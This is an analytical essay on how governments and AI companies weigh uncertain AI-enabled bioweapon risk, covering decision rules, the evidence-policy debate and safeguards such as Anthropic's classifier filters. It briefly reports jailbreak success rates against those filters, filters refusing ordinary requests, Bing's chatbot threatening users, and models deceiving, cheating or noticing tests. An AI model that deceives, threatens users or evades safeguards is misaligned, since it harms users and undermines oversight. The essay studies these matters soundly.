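A handful of cases therefore can't show how likely an AI-enabled attack is. They are better evidence about responses, because the harm and expense of a response depend much less on whether the warning was true. Stronger cockpit doors and a fuller no-fly list would have been minor mistakes if al-Qaida had never hijacked a plane, as would stockpiling swine flu vaccine in 1976 without using it. Vaccinating 40 million people instead paralysed some of them for no benefit, and invading Iraq was a catastrophe that later findings couldn't undo.

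This history gives some support to acting on strategic warning alone when a measure is cheap, works against more than one version of the threat, and can be withdrawn, but none to drastic action on the same evidence. The swine flu and Iraq cases also suggest deciding beforehand what would count as a reason to stop, because in both cases reassuring evidence arrived in time but the people in charge carried on.

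## Rules for deciding before the event

Suppose a government could pay $1 billion a year for a measure that removes a tenth of the epidemic risk AI has added. No attack has happened, and estimates of the added risk differ at least tenfold. Economists, lawyers and politicians have proposed several rules for decisions like this one, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the government should pay.

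### Multiplying harm by probability

The usual rule in economics is expected value, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Governments often value a prevented death at several million dollars, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion. If AI raises the yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points, the gap between the experts' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%, the expected loss is $12 billion a year. By this rule, the government should pay up to $1.2 billion a year for a measure that removes a tenth of that loss.

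If the rise is only a tenth as large, or 0.12 points, the measure is worth up to $120 million, and paying for it would waste $880 million a year. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely would value the measure at $660 million and refuse to pay for it. They would need to be about 81% sure of the higher figure to agree.

The value placed on preventing a death can also change the answer. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, give $6 million to $7 million as a common figure and cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that recommended doubling it for deaths from terrorism. At $6.5 million a death, the measure is worth only $780 million even if AI adds 1.2 points. At $13 million, it is worth $1.56 billion.

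The size of the epidemic matters more. If it killed 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, rather than 100,000, the measure would be worth $30 billion a year instead of $1.2 billion. But most of the victims might live abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if deaths were spread evenly and its government counted only Americans, the $1.2 billion would shrink to $48 million. That is a good reason for countries to share the cost.

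### Working backwards from the cost

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, start from the cost instead of the probability. Their break-even method asks how likely an attack would have to be for the spending to pay for itself:

break-even yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss from an attack × share of the risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart applied this break-even test to domestic counterterrorism in the United States, where they estimated that annual spending had risen by $75 billion since 2001. They put the losses at $500 million for the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, up to $5 billion for the London bombings of 2005, and $200 billion for 11 September. If the extra spending halved the risk, it would break even only if the country would otherwise suffer 300 Boston-sized attacks a year, 30 London-sized ones, or three on the scale of 11 September every four years. They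 found that implausible. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget was easier to justify. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would break even if the country would otherwise suffer one attack like 11 September every 60 years. Strengthened cockpit doors also seemed worth the money.

The $1 billion measure breaks even only if AI adds at least one percentage point to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million, 0.04 points is enough. Someone who thinks AI adds 0.12 points should therefore pay for the measure only if they expect the larger epidemic.

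With this method, people still have to judge whether the break-even figure is plausible. Mueller and Stewart could compare theirs with a record of 54 cases in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States in the 12 years after 2001, killing 19 people. No such record exists for AI-enabled epidemics, so people can compare the 1% figure only with forecasts.

Break-even analysis can still settle some cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) that it can work without exact probabilities if the uncertainty has limits. If AI adds between 0.12 and 1.2 percentage points of risk, a measure that removes a tenth of that added risk is worth between $120 million and $1.2 billion. A government should adopt the measure if it costs less than that range and reject it if it costs more. A price of $1 billion falls within the range,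 so the method can't settle that case.

### Planning for the worst case

Some people doubt that anyone can put even rough limits on such a risk. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. One rule for decisions under uncertainty is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who doesn't know the odds and follows maximin would choose B, and most people would probably agree.

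Gardiner, building on the work of John Rawls, thought maximin suited cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains from taking the risk. He added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein expects heavy restrictions on AI to sacrifice large improvements in health and safety as well as money, so they fit the condition about gains badly. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a terrible but not catastrophic hazard with a 90% chance of happening. *Maximin* (2020) concludes that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators.

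Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends maximin for AI, mainly with human extinction in mind. He argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can calculate that risk precisely. But a measure can reduce a risk without improving the worst outcome, which is all that maximin considers. The $1 billion measure would leave nine tenths of the added risk in place, so the worst outcome of paying for it is an epidemic plus a $1 billion bill. Maximin, strictly applied, would reject it. Tokson's case is stronger if it rests on rough probabilities, and he does argue that experts' best guesses are good enough to act on.

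### Regret

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a rule for choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the choice that would have been best in hindsight.

| | If AI adds 1.2 points | If AI adds 0.12 points | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 billion | 0 | $880 million | $880 million |
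| Refuse | $200 million | 0 | $200 million |

On these figures, the government should refuse the measure. Even if the risk were high, it would lose little by refusing, because the measure would be worth only slightly more than it cost.

The rule gives the opposite answer if the columns list events instead of estimates of the risk. In a year when the measure would have stopped an epidemic, the regret from refusing is $999 billion, the $1 trillion loss minus the $1 billion saved. In any other year, the regret from paying is $1 billion. Paying is now the better choice under the rule, at any price up to $500 billion, because the calculation leaves out how rarely the measure would make a difference. People who say they would rather regret wasted money than a pandemic are reasoning in this second way.

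### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government must still weigh the cost of a measure, because the declaration specifies "cost-effective" ones.

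Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) rejects them in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because they lead "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule that forbids risky options would leave none available.

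Restrictions on biological AI could cause deaths by delaying vaccines and drugs. At the higher estimate, the $1 billion measure would prevent 120 expected deaths a year (a tenth of 1.2% of 100,000). If the delays caused 120 more deaths a year, the measure would save no lives on balance, even if it were free. At the lower estimate, 12 such deaths a year would cancel the benefit. Nobody seems to have measured how many deaths safeguards cause through such delays.

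Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends the narrower rule that precautions against the worst case make sense when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits distant, and the probabilities may be unknown. The first two reasons explain why a government might spend less than expected value warrants, but they don't justify spending more than that.

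In his 2024 paper, Sunstein says regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He also notes that two examples earlier writers used to argue for strong precaution, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now "look badly out of date". A government could likewise be too cautious about AI.

### The one percent doctrine

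The journalist Ron Suskind describes a much more aggressive rule in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

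If an epidemic with 100,000 deaths were certain every year, a measure that stopped one in ten would be worth $100 billion a year. At a 1% risk, its expected value is $1 billion, so the doctrine overvalues it a hundredfold. The experts' estimate of 1.5% a year would trigger the doctrine. Their estimate of 0.3% a year would not, but it adds up to about 1.2% over four years, so whether the doctrine applies depends on the period an official chooses.

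The doctrine also gives contradictory advice if officials apply it to the side effects of their own response. Before invading Iraq on thin evidence, they would also have had to treat a 1% chance that the war would create new terrorists as a certainty. Cheney was right that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify acting without proof. But a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion justifies spending only up to $10 billion to remove it, not the $1 trillion that a certain loss would justify.

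### When the rarest outcomes dominate the sum

The calculations so far use a single epidemic size. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the most extreme outcomes can outweigh all the others. People have very little experience of rare outcomes, so they can't confidently give the worst ones a negligible probability. Economists say that such outcomes have a *fat tail*, the heavy-tailed pattern also seen in deaths from terrorist attacks.

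As an invented example, suppose an epidemic that kills 100,000 people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm from larger epidemics depends on how quickly their probability falls as the death toll rises.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Expected deaths a year if each tenfold increase is 25 times as rare | Expected deaths a year if it is 5 times as rare |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
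| 1 million | 40 | 200 |
| 10 million | 16 | 400 |
| 100 million | 6 | 800 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 1,600 |
| Total | 165 | 3,100 |

The ratio of 25 comes from one of the curves that Clauset and Woodard fitted to past terrorist attacks. With that ratio, a government could ignore epidemics above 10 million deaths and hardly change the total expected deaths. With a ratio of 5, more than half of the expected deaths come from an epidemic with a 1 in 625,000 chance of happening each year, and nobody has data on epidemics that rare.

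Weitzman proved that under certain assumptions the expected loss has no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". His main example was climate change, but he also listed biotechnology and pandemics as candidates. He worried less about genetically modified crops, partly because countless genetic combinations have already occurred in nature and very few have survived. That is a reason to expect few accidents, but it is less reassuring about people who set out to do harm. Weitzman admitted that he didn't know how much caution his theorem justified, but he objected to treating a probability as zero just because it is small and imprecise.

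The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows that the tail has to be very fat, and that the harm must grow without limit as people's consumption falls towards zero. A society that valued harm this way would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision, and real societies don't behave like that. Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Some were severe, especially during wars, but the pattern did not suggest a tail fat enough for the theorem.

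Nordhaus is more convincing about infinite losses, at least when losses are counted in deaths, because deaths cannot exceed the world's population. But the column with a ratio of 5 shows that rare outcomes can also account for most of a finite total, and Nordhaus agrees that they sometimes matter a great deal. He adds that an extreme outcome should not affect a decision if no available policy would prevent it. A filter that stops beginners might not stop a well-equipped expert, who is more likely to cause the largest epidemics. In that case, the government should exclude most of the 3,100 deaths when it estimates the filter's value.

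### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about whether to develop wild land. People who leave a valley alone can still build on it later, but they can't restore it if they destroy it and then learn that it was valuable. An irreversible choice therefore has a hidden drawback, because it gives up the chance to use later information. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*.

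Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is irreversible because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a year-long trial would show whether it is. The table uses invented values in billions of dollars.

| | Safe (90%) | Dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | +5 | −25 | +2 |
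| Wait for the trial and release them only if safe | +4 | 0 | +3.6 |
| Offer the model on the company's own servers now and withdraw it if dangerous | +5 | −1 | +4.4 |

Releasing the weights now has a positive expected value, but waiting for the trial's results is better. If the company learned nothing from the trial, waiting would be worth only $1 billion on average, and releasing immediately would be better. Offering the model on the company's own servers is the best option because the company can reverse that decision, though the example assumes that users would benefit as much as they would from having the weights.

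It makes sense for a government to delay a precaution if useful information will arrive in time and any losses in the meantime can be reversed, but deaths can't be. It could take centuries without an attack to settle the question, while a laboratory trial takes about a year. Even a one-year delay in the $1 billion measure would mean 120 expected deaths at the higher estimate. Weitzman notes that climate catastrophes develop more slowly than some others, which leaves more time to correct a mistake than with biotechnology.

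Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that regulation based on managing known risks cannot prevent harm that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. Her argument is reasonable for mistakes that hurt few people and are easy to correct, but it is a poor reason to delay guarding against a deliberate epidemic, which people have already foreseen and which could kill many before anyone had time to learn.

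But regulation can be hard to undo too. A Cato Institute analysis of American counterterrorism finds that officials keep security measures that aren't cost-effective because they fear the reaction to relaxing them. A licensing system for biological AI could last in the same way, and researchers who left the field because of it might not come back. Weitzman saw a similar dilemma in climate policy, where greenhouse gases build up irreversibly but a country can't recover money it spent on clean technology that proves unnecessary.

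Whether a measure is reversible can therefore matter as much as its price. If the government can cancel the $1 billion payment each year, someone who is 90% sure of the higher risk estimate can start paying now and stop if a trial is reassuring. If the measure needs $10 billion for buildings with no other use, the same person has more reason to wait for the trial.

### Pascal's mugging

A weakness of expected value is that a vast possible harm can dominate a decision even when it is very unlikely. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward later. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a tiny chance of it outweighs the wallet. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. Critics of precaution worry that anyone could win a policy argument the same way, by describing a large enough catastrophe.

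The objection is fair against estimates that rely on a billion deaths at odds of 1 in 625,000, but much weaker against the central forecasts. A rise of 0.12 percentage points is about 1 chance in 830 a year, and a rise of 1.2 points is about 1 in 83. People buy insurance against less likely events. These forecasts may still be wrong, but that is a separate objection.

One way to keep tiny chances of enormous harm from dictating policy is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as 1 in a million a year. Weitzman considers such cut-offs arbitrary. They are also easy to misuse, because an official could divide a risk of 1 in 100,000 into 20 separate routes to an attack, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, and ignore them all. A cut-off therefore makes sense only if it applies to the total risk from all routes.

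A government could also require that a measure be justified under several estimates of the risk, so that the decision doesn't depend on a single catastrophe scenario. Those estimates range very widely if each death is valued at $10 million.

| Estimate of what AI adds | Extra expected deaths a year | Value of removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model | 12,000 | $12 billion |
| The same model with its reviewers' numbers | about 6,000 | $6 billion |
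| 1.2 points, 100,000 deaths | 1,200 | $1.2 billion |
| 0.12 points, 100,000 deaths | 120 | $120 million |
| Risk extended from past terrorism, then multiplied by five | 24 | $24 million |

The $1 billion measure passes under three of the five estimates, but counting the estimates like votes would be misleading because two come from the same model. A measure that costs less than $24 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk passes under all five, so a government could fund it without deciding which estimate is right.

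The last reply compares the measure with other uses of the money. The $1 billion would save an expected 120 lives at the higher estimate, or about $8 million per life, and 12 at the lower estimate, or about $83 million per life. A vaccination programme that saved one life per $1 million would save 1,000 people with the same money. Mueller and Stewart call it irresponsible for officials to spend public money on measures that save few lives when the money could save many elsewhere. This comparison answers the mugger's argument, because officials have to weigh spending on one frightening scenario against every other use of the money, including spending on other frightening scenarios. It also favours measures such as better outbreak detection, which would save people from natural diseases even if nobody attempted an attack.

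## The dispute over how much evidence policy should require

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest AI developers write safety plans and follow them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but according to Transformer he also said that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that evidence matters, but they disagree about what a government may do while it has little.

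### Tobacco, oil and the demand for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. The available evidence is biased because researchers study what they can measure and companies publish what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Harms without precedent leave the least evidence, so a government that acts only on observed harm will do the least about them.

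Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth in 1986. The successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes were not strong evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still get through nine in a row about 5% of the time. But the warnings were also evidence, so the case is a better argument against ignoring unwelcome evidence than against asking for evidence.

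Casper and colleagues also suspect the motives behind some of these demands. They ask readers to guess who made three statements, each calling for better evidence before anyone acts. The statements come from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer opposing climate action in 1990, and Lofgren's 2024 letter about AI. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

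The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuel companies proves less than it seems to. Tobacco companies asked for more proof when a lot already existed (the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men), whereas nobody has evidence of AI-enabled attacks. Dishonest people can also make sound arguments, and many people who want evidence about AI have no commercial interest in it. The comparison is still a good reason to ask what AI companies know privately. Fossil fuel companies publicly cast doubt on warming that their internal reports had predicted, and more published research would not have revealed those reports.

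The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the suspect chemicals in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole over Antarctica, and it was clearly right to act on the prediction. But chemists could test the reactions behind that prediction in a laboratory. The prediction about AI depends on a chatbot's advice helping beginners succeed at lab work, and the largest trial so far found no significant effect.

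Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

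Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email expressing concern can help the other side in court. An AI company that studied its bioweapon risks thoroughly could likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit against it.

Critics object that paperwork is a burden and that disclosure leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if disclosures persuade a democracy to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. Their claim that the downside of registration is practically negligible is less convincing, because they don't measure it. Some of the most useful reports could go only to officials, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone with a dangerous virus could also help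 an attacker.

### Rules that produce evidence

One article that Casper and colleagues criticise is a 2024 call for science-based AI policy by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that policy might have to address uncertain risks, but wanted a risk to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. Casper and colleagues considered the article's proposed milestones so vague that existing work arguably met some of them. They also pointed out that five of the 17 authors had ties, not listed in the article, to companies that regulation might affect. The article later included a note that some affiliations were missing, without identifying them.

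Bommasani and many of the same co-authors have since explained more fully what they count as evidence. Standards differ between fields. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. Under the medical standard, the case that AI raises the risk of bioweapons rests on a handful of uplift trials with mixed results. The economic standard would add expert forecasts and models such as Righetti's, most of which suggest that capable AI would add some risk. The group does not choose between the two standards, and it lists what would be credible evidence on AI and bioweapons among the questions on which the field has not agreed.

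They also argue that policy should speed up evidence gathering. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm after release. They want legal protection for outsiders who try in good faith to get past a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of service often forbid. Casper and colleagues ask for much the same things, so the two sides nearly agree on process rules. They still disagree about whether governments should restrict anything before the evidence arrives.

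Bommasani's group and Transformer both favour agreeing on the response in advance. Under an *if-then commitment*, a company or government promises specific protections if a model shows a certain ability. In an example Transformer takes from the researcher Holden Karnofsky, the trigger is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does.

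If-then rules proved hard for companies to apply because their tests didn't clearly show whether the condition had been met. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the trigger, but it could not rule out that further testing would show it had. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI did the same with two of its systems, as a "precautionary approach". An if-then rule therefore also needs a clause for cases where nobody can tell whether its condition is true.

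### What AI adds to the library

Sceptics' more basic objection is that the evidence for present danger is poor. Their main test is whether AI adds *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond that from search engines, textbooks and other existing sources. If a chatbot gives correct instructions to 100 would-be poisoners and 95 of them could have found them in a library, at most five are more dangerous because of the chatbot. Without this test, a government might restrict chatbots for repeating what anyone can look up.

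Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, applied the test to the published studies and found the evidence weak. In one early exercise, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the organisers concluded that AI would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Nobody attempted the task with only the internet, so the exercise could not show that AI added anything. Peppin and colleagues found three studies that included this comparison. Two reported no significant difference. The third, from Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" for an older model but did not make clear whether the result was statistically significant. All three involved the same contractor, so they were not fully independent.

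Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They wanted researchers to study the whole route from idea to release, because information is only an early part of it. They added that dismissing the possibility of future harm "would be irresponsible".

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but people can measure it badly. Trials too small to detect a doubling of the success rate can't show that AI adds nothing. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If each of ten successive models raises a beginner's chance of success by 10% over the model before, the tenth leaves the beginner about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first. A company that compares each new model with what is already available would see only a 10% increase each time. Information can also be online without people being able to use it. Jasper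 Götting of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and "trying and probably failing" to assemble the pieces.

Lentzos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from the history of weapons programmes. They argued that if biological weapons were easy to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have satisfactory ones, and they called the anticipated risk from AI "hypothetical". But those programmes failed without AI, so their record can't show how much it would have helped. They still wanted attention paid to AI, but asked for structured assessments in place of alarming headlines and worried that a narrow focus on AI would distract from other threats.

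The debate also attracts funding and the attention of senior officials, and a biosecurity group may raise more money by describing a pandemic than a failed batch of ricin. That is a reason to check warnings carefully, but it doesn't refute them, just as the tobacco industry's conduct doesn't refute a request for evidence about AI. Sceptics can have interests too. Four of the 13 people who wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which stricter rules could affect.

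Some of these sceptics have since changed their emphasis, though none seems to have publicly withdrawn the earlier conclusions. Peppin and colleagues first released their review in December 2024. In the final version, from June 2025, they considered newer models that did well on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and still found no immediate threat. Three of them, Casper, Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, then helped write the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, which is noticeably less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues write that controlled studies and tests suggest AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but they call for larger studies to confirm this. More than 30 people wrote the report, so this statement may not match any one contributor's opinion.

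Lentzos still stresses the need for existing expertise. Her co-author Hailey Wingo told Transformer in February 2026 that current systems might help an attacker decide where to release a germ, and that this could be a bigger near-term risk than help with designing one. Her worry is more specific than anything in the 2024 article, but it fits that article's advice to look beyond the biology. Most uplift trials don't test whether AI helps with choosing a release site.

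### Resilience before restriction

Kapoor and Bommasani now argue for a different priority, resilience. In November 2026, they and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They favour many kinds of defence, but think resilience is the most neglected and "must become central". RAND (2026), which also wants resilience to be the main goal of AI policy, defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For biology, that would include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and developing drugs that work against many viruses.

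*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the fullest argument for this order of priorities. The essay appeared in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that also published Kapoor and colleagues' article. It argues that a government measure is harder to justify if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on releasing a capable model would do at least the first two.

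The essay also argues that restrictions are unlikely to last. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, but they had some chance of working because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the essay estimates that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months. Keeping a capability scarce for longer would require licensing models and limiting what researchers can publish, and the essay argues that supporters of restriction should say where they would stop.

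A rough calculation shows why the length of the delay matters. In the higher forecast, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. A perfect restriction that postponed this increase by three months would prevent 300 expected deaths in total. Defences that removed a tenth of the added risk would prevent 120 every year, and would exceed that total after two and a half years. If the restriction held for three years, it would prevent 3,600 expected deaths, and the defences would take 30 years to prevent as many.

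Defences also take time to build, so a few months of delay are more useful to a government that uses them to build. The essay concedes that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. It also concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and a policy that relies on resilience depends on someone funding the defences. According to Transformer, the US government cut nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025.

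Resilience and restriction also overlap. Compulsory screening of DNA orders limits what companies may sell, burdens thousands of honest customers, and guards against an attack that has not happened. It therefore has two of the three features the essay treats as warning signs. The better argument for screening is that it works against attackers whether or not they use AI, so its value does not depend on the outcome of the dispute about chatbots. David Manheim, who studies long-term risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI.

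### The evidence dilemma, in 2025 and in 2026

These positions are all responses to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates, so a government can act too early or too late.

The dilemma is worse for biology than for most uses of AI. Criminals attempt fraud and hacking constantly, so investigators can study real cases within months. Researchers who tried to measure directly whether AI helps people make a biological weapon could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing their results might help an attacker. Governments often classify what they know about real weapons programmes.

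The report's wording on biology shows how the evidence has developed. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described growing evidence that AI was "lowering some barriers" to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. Key evidence about malicious actors was confidential, so readers had to take part of this on trust. An October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, described companies' new safeguards as a "precautionary measure".

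The February 2026 edition is firmer about what AI can do, describing systems that match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. It repeats that AI can lower barriers of expertise, but stresses that "substantial uncertainty remains" about what this means for actual risk, because materials are hard to obtain and trials are hard to run. It calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed, with one recent study finding substantial help and earlier ones finding little or none. Between the two editions, the evidence about models' knowledge improved much more than the evidence about what an attacker could do with the models.

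The chair of the report, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at its launch that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The examples in that article are mainly deception, cheating and models that notice when someone is testing them, so readers should not take the remark as a claim about bioweapons. The report makes no policy recommendations, and Bengio said the decision was now up to policymakers.

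### Who has to prove what

Courts decide who carries the burden of proof before a trial begins, because the evidence may be inconclusive and one side still has to lose. Regulators similarly assign the burden in advance. A company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while for many other products the government has to show that they are harmful.

The evidence on AI and bioweapons is likely to stay inconclusive for some time, so who bears the burden of proof can decide whether safeguards are required. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, for example, showed neither that the model was dangerous nor that it was safe. Those results would justify extra safeguards if developers had to prove safety, but not if critics had to prove danger. A company that acts because it "could not rule out" a danger has accepted the burden itself. AI as Normal Technology places the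 burden on whoever wants a restriction, and makes it heavier for more precautionary measures.

Peppin and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is good advice about what to believe, but people often sensibly guard against things they don't expect, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. How sure a government needs to be before acting depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In the earlier example, a measure that removes a tenth of the added risk and costs $1 billion a year is justified only if the government has about 81% confidence in the higher estimate of that risk. At $300 million a year, 17% confidence is enough, and below $120 million the measure is worth paying for under either estimate. This supports both Bommasani and colleagues' request for stronger evidence behind more committal policies and Casper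 and colleagues' view that cheap reporting rules need very little evidence.

Several of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Larger trials could show whether current models help people do laboratory work. Researchers can measure how soon downloadable models catch up with the best ones, which largely determines how long a restriction would work. Companies could publish how much their safety reports cost to write and how often their filters block legitimate scientists.

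Other disagreements would remain even after all of that research. Suppose two officials agree that a filter blocks 100,000 legitimate questions for every attacker it stops. One may think this is justified because it might prevent an epidemic, while the other thinks it is wrong to hinder so many honest people because of one criminal. They may also disagree about whether a toolmaker should bear the consequences of other people's crimes, or whether a death caused by a delayed vaccine is as bad as one caused by an attack that the government failed to prevent. These disagreements are about values, but the people having them can easily mistake them for disagreements about evidence.

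Transformer suggests that anyone who sincerely wants evidence-based rules should be able to say in advance which findings would trigger them, and that refusing to do so is grounds for suspicion. It is also fair to ask supporters of restrictions which findings would change their minds. If neither side can name a success rate among beginners that would change its mind, a larger laboratory trial is unlikely to bring them closer to agreement.

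## Measures taken before any attack, and the evidence behind each

By December 2026, AI companies, DNA manufacturers and several governments had taken steps against AI-enabled biological attacks, although none was known to have happened. These steps require very different amounts of evidence to justify. Withholding a new AI model makes sense only if the model is dangerous, while screening orders for synthetic DNA would be worthwhile even without AI.

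### Anthropic and the "cannot rule out" standard

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections that none of its earlier models had, following a rule it had written in advance. Anthropic says the rule covers any model that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using biological and other mass-casualty weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the rule also covers any model that the company has not yet shown to be well below that level. Inconclusive tests are therefore enough to trigger the protections.

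Anthropic had not determined from its tests whether Opus 4 reached the capability threshold, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them.

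Anthropic's main protection is a set of filters, which are separate AI programs that read questions and answers as they appear and block a narrow class of them. Anthropic designed the filters to stop extended help with a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so that copying a whole model would take long enough for someone to notice.

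In Anthropic's 2025 study of a prototype of the filters, 86% of simulated attempts to trick the model succeeded without the filters, compared with 4.4% with them. The filters raised computing costs by about 24% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 the company reported that a newer version refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and added about 1% to computing costs.

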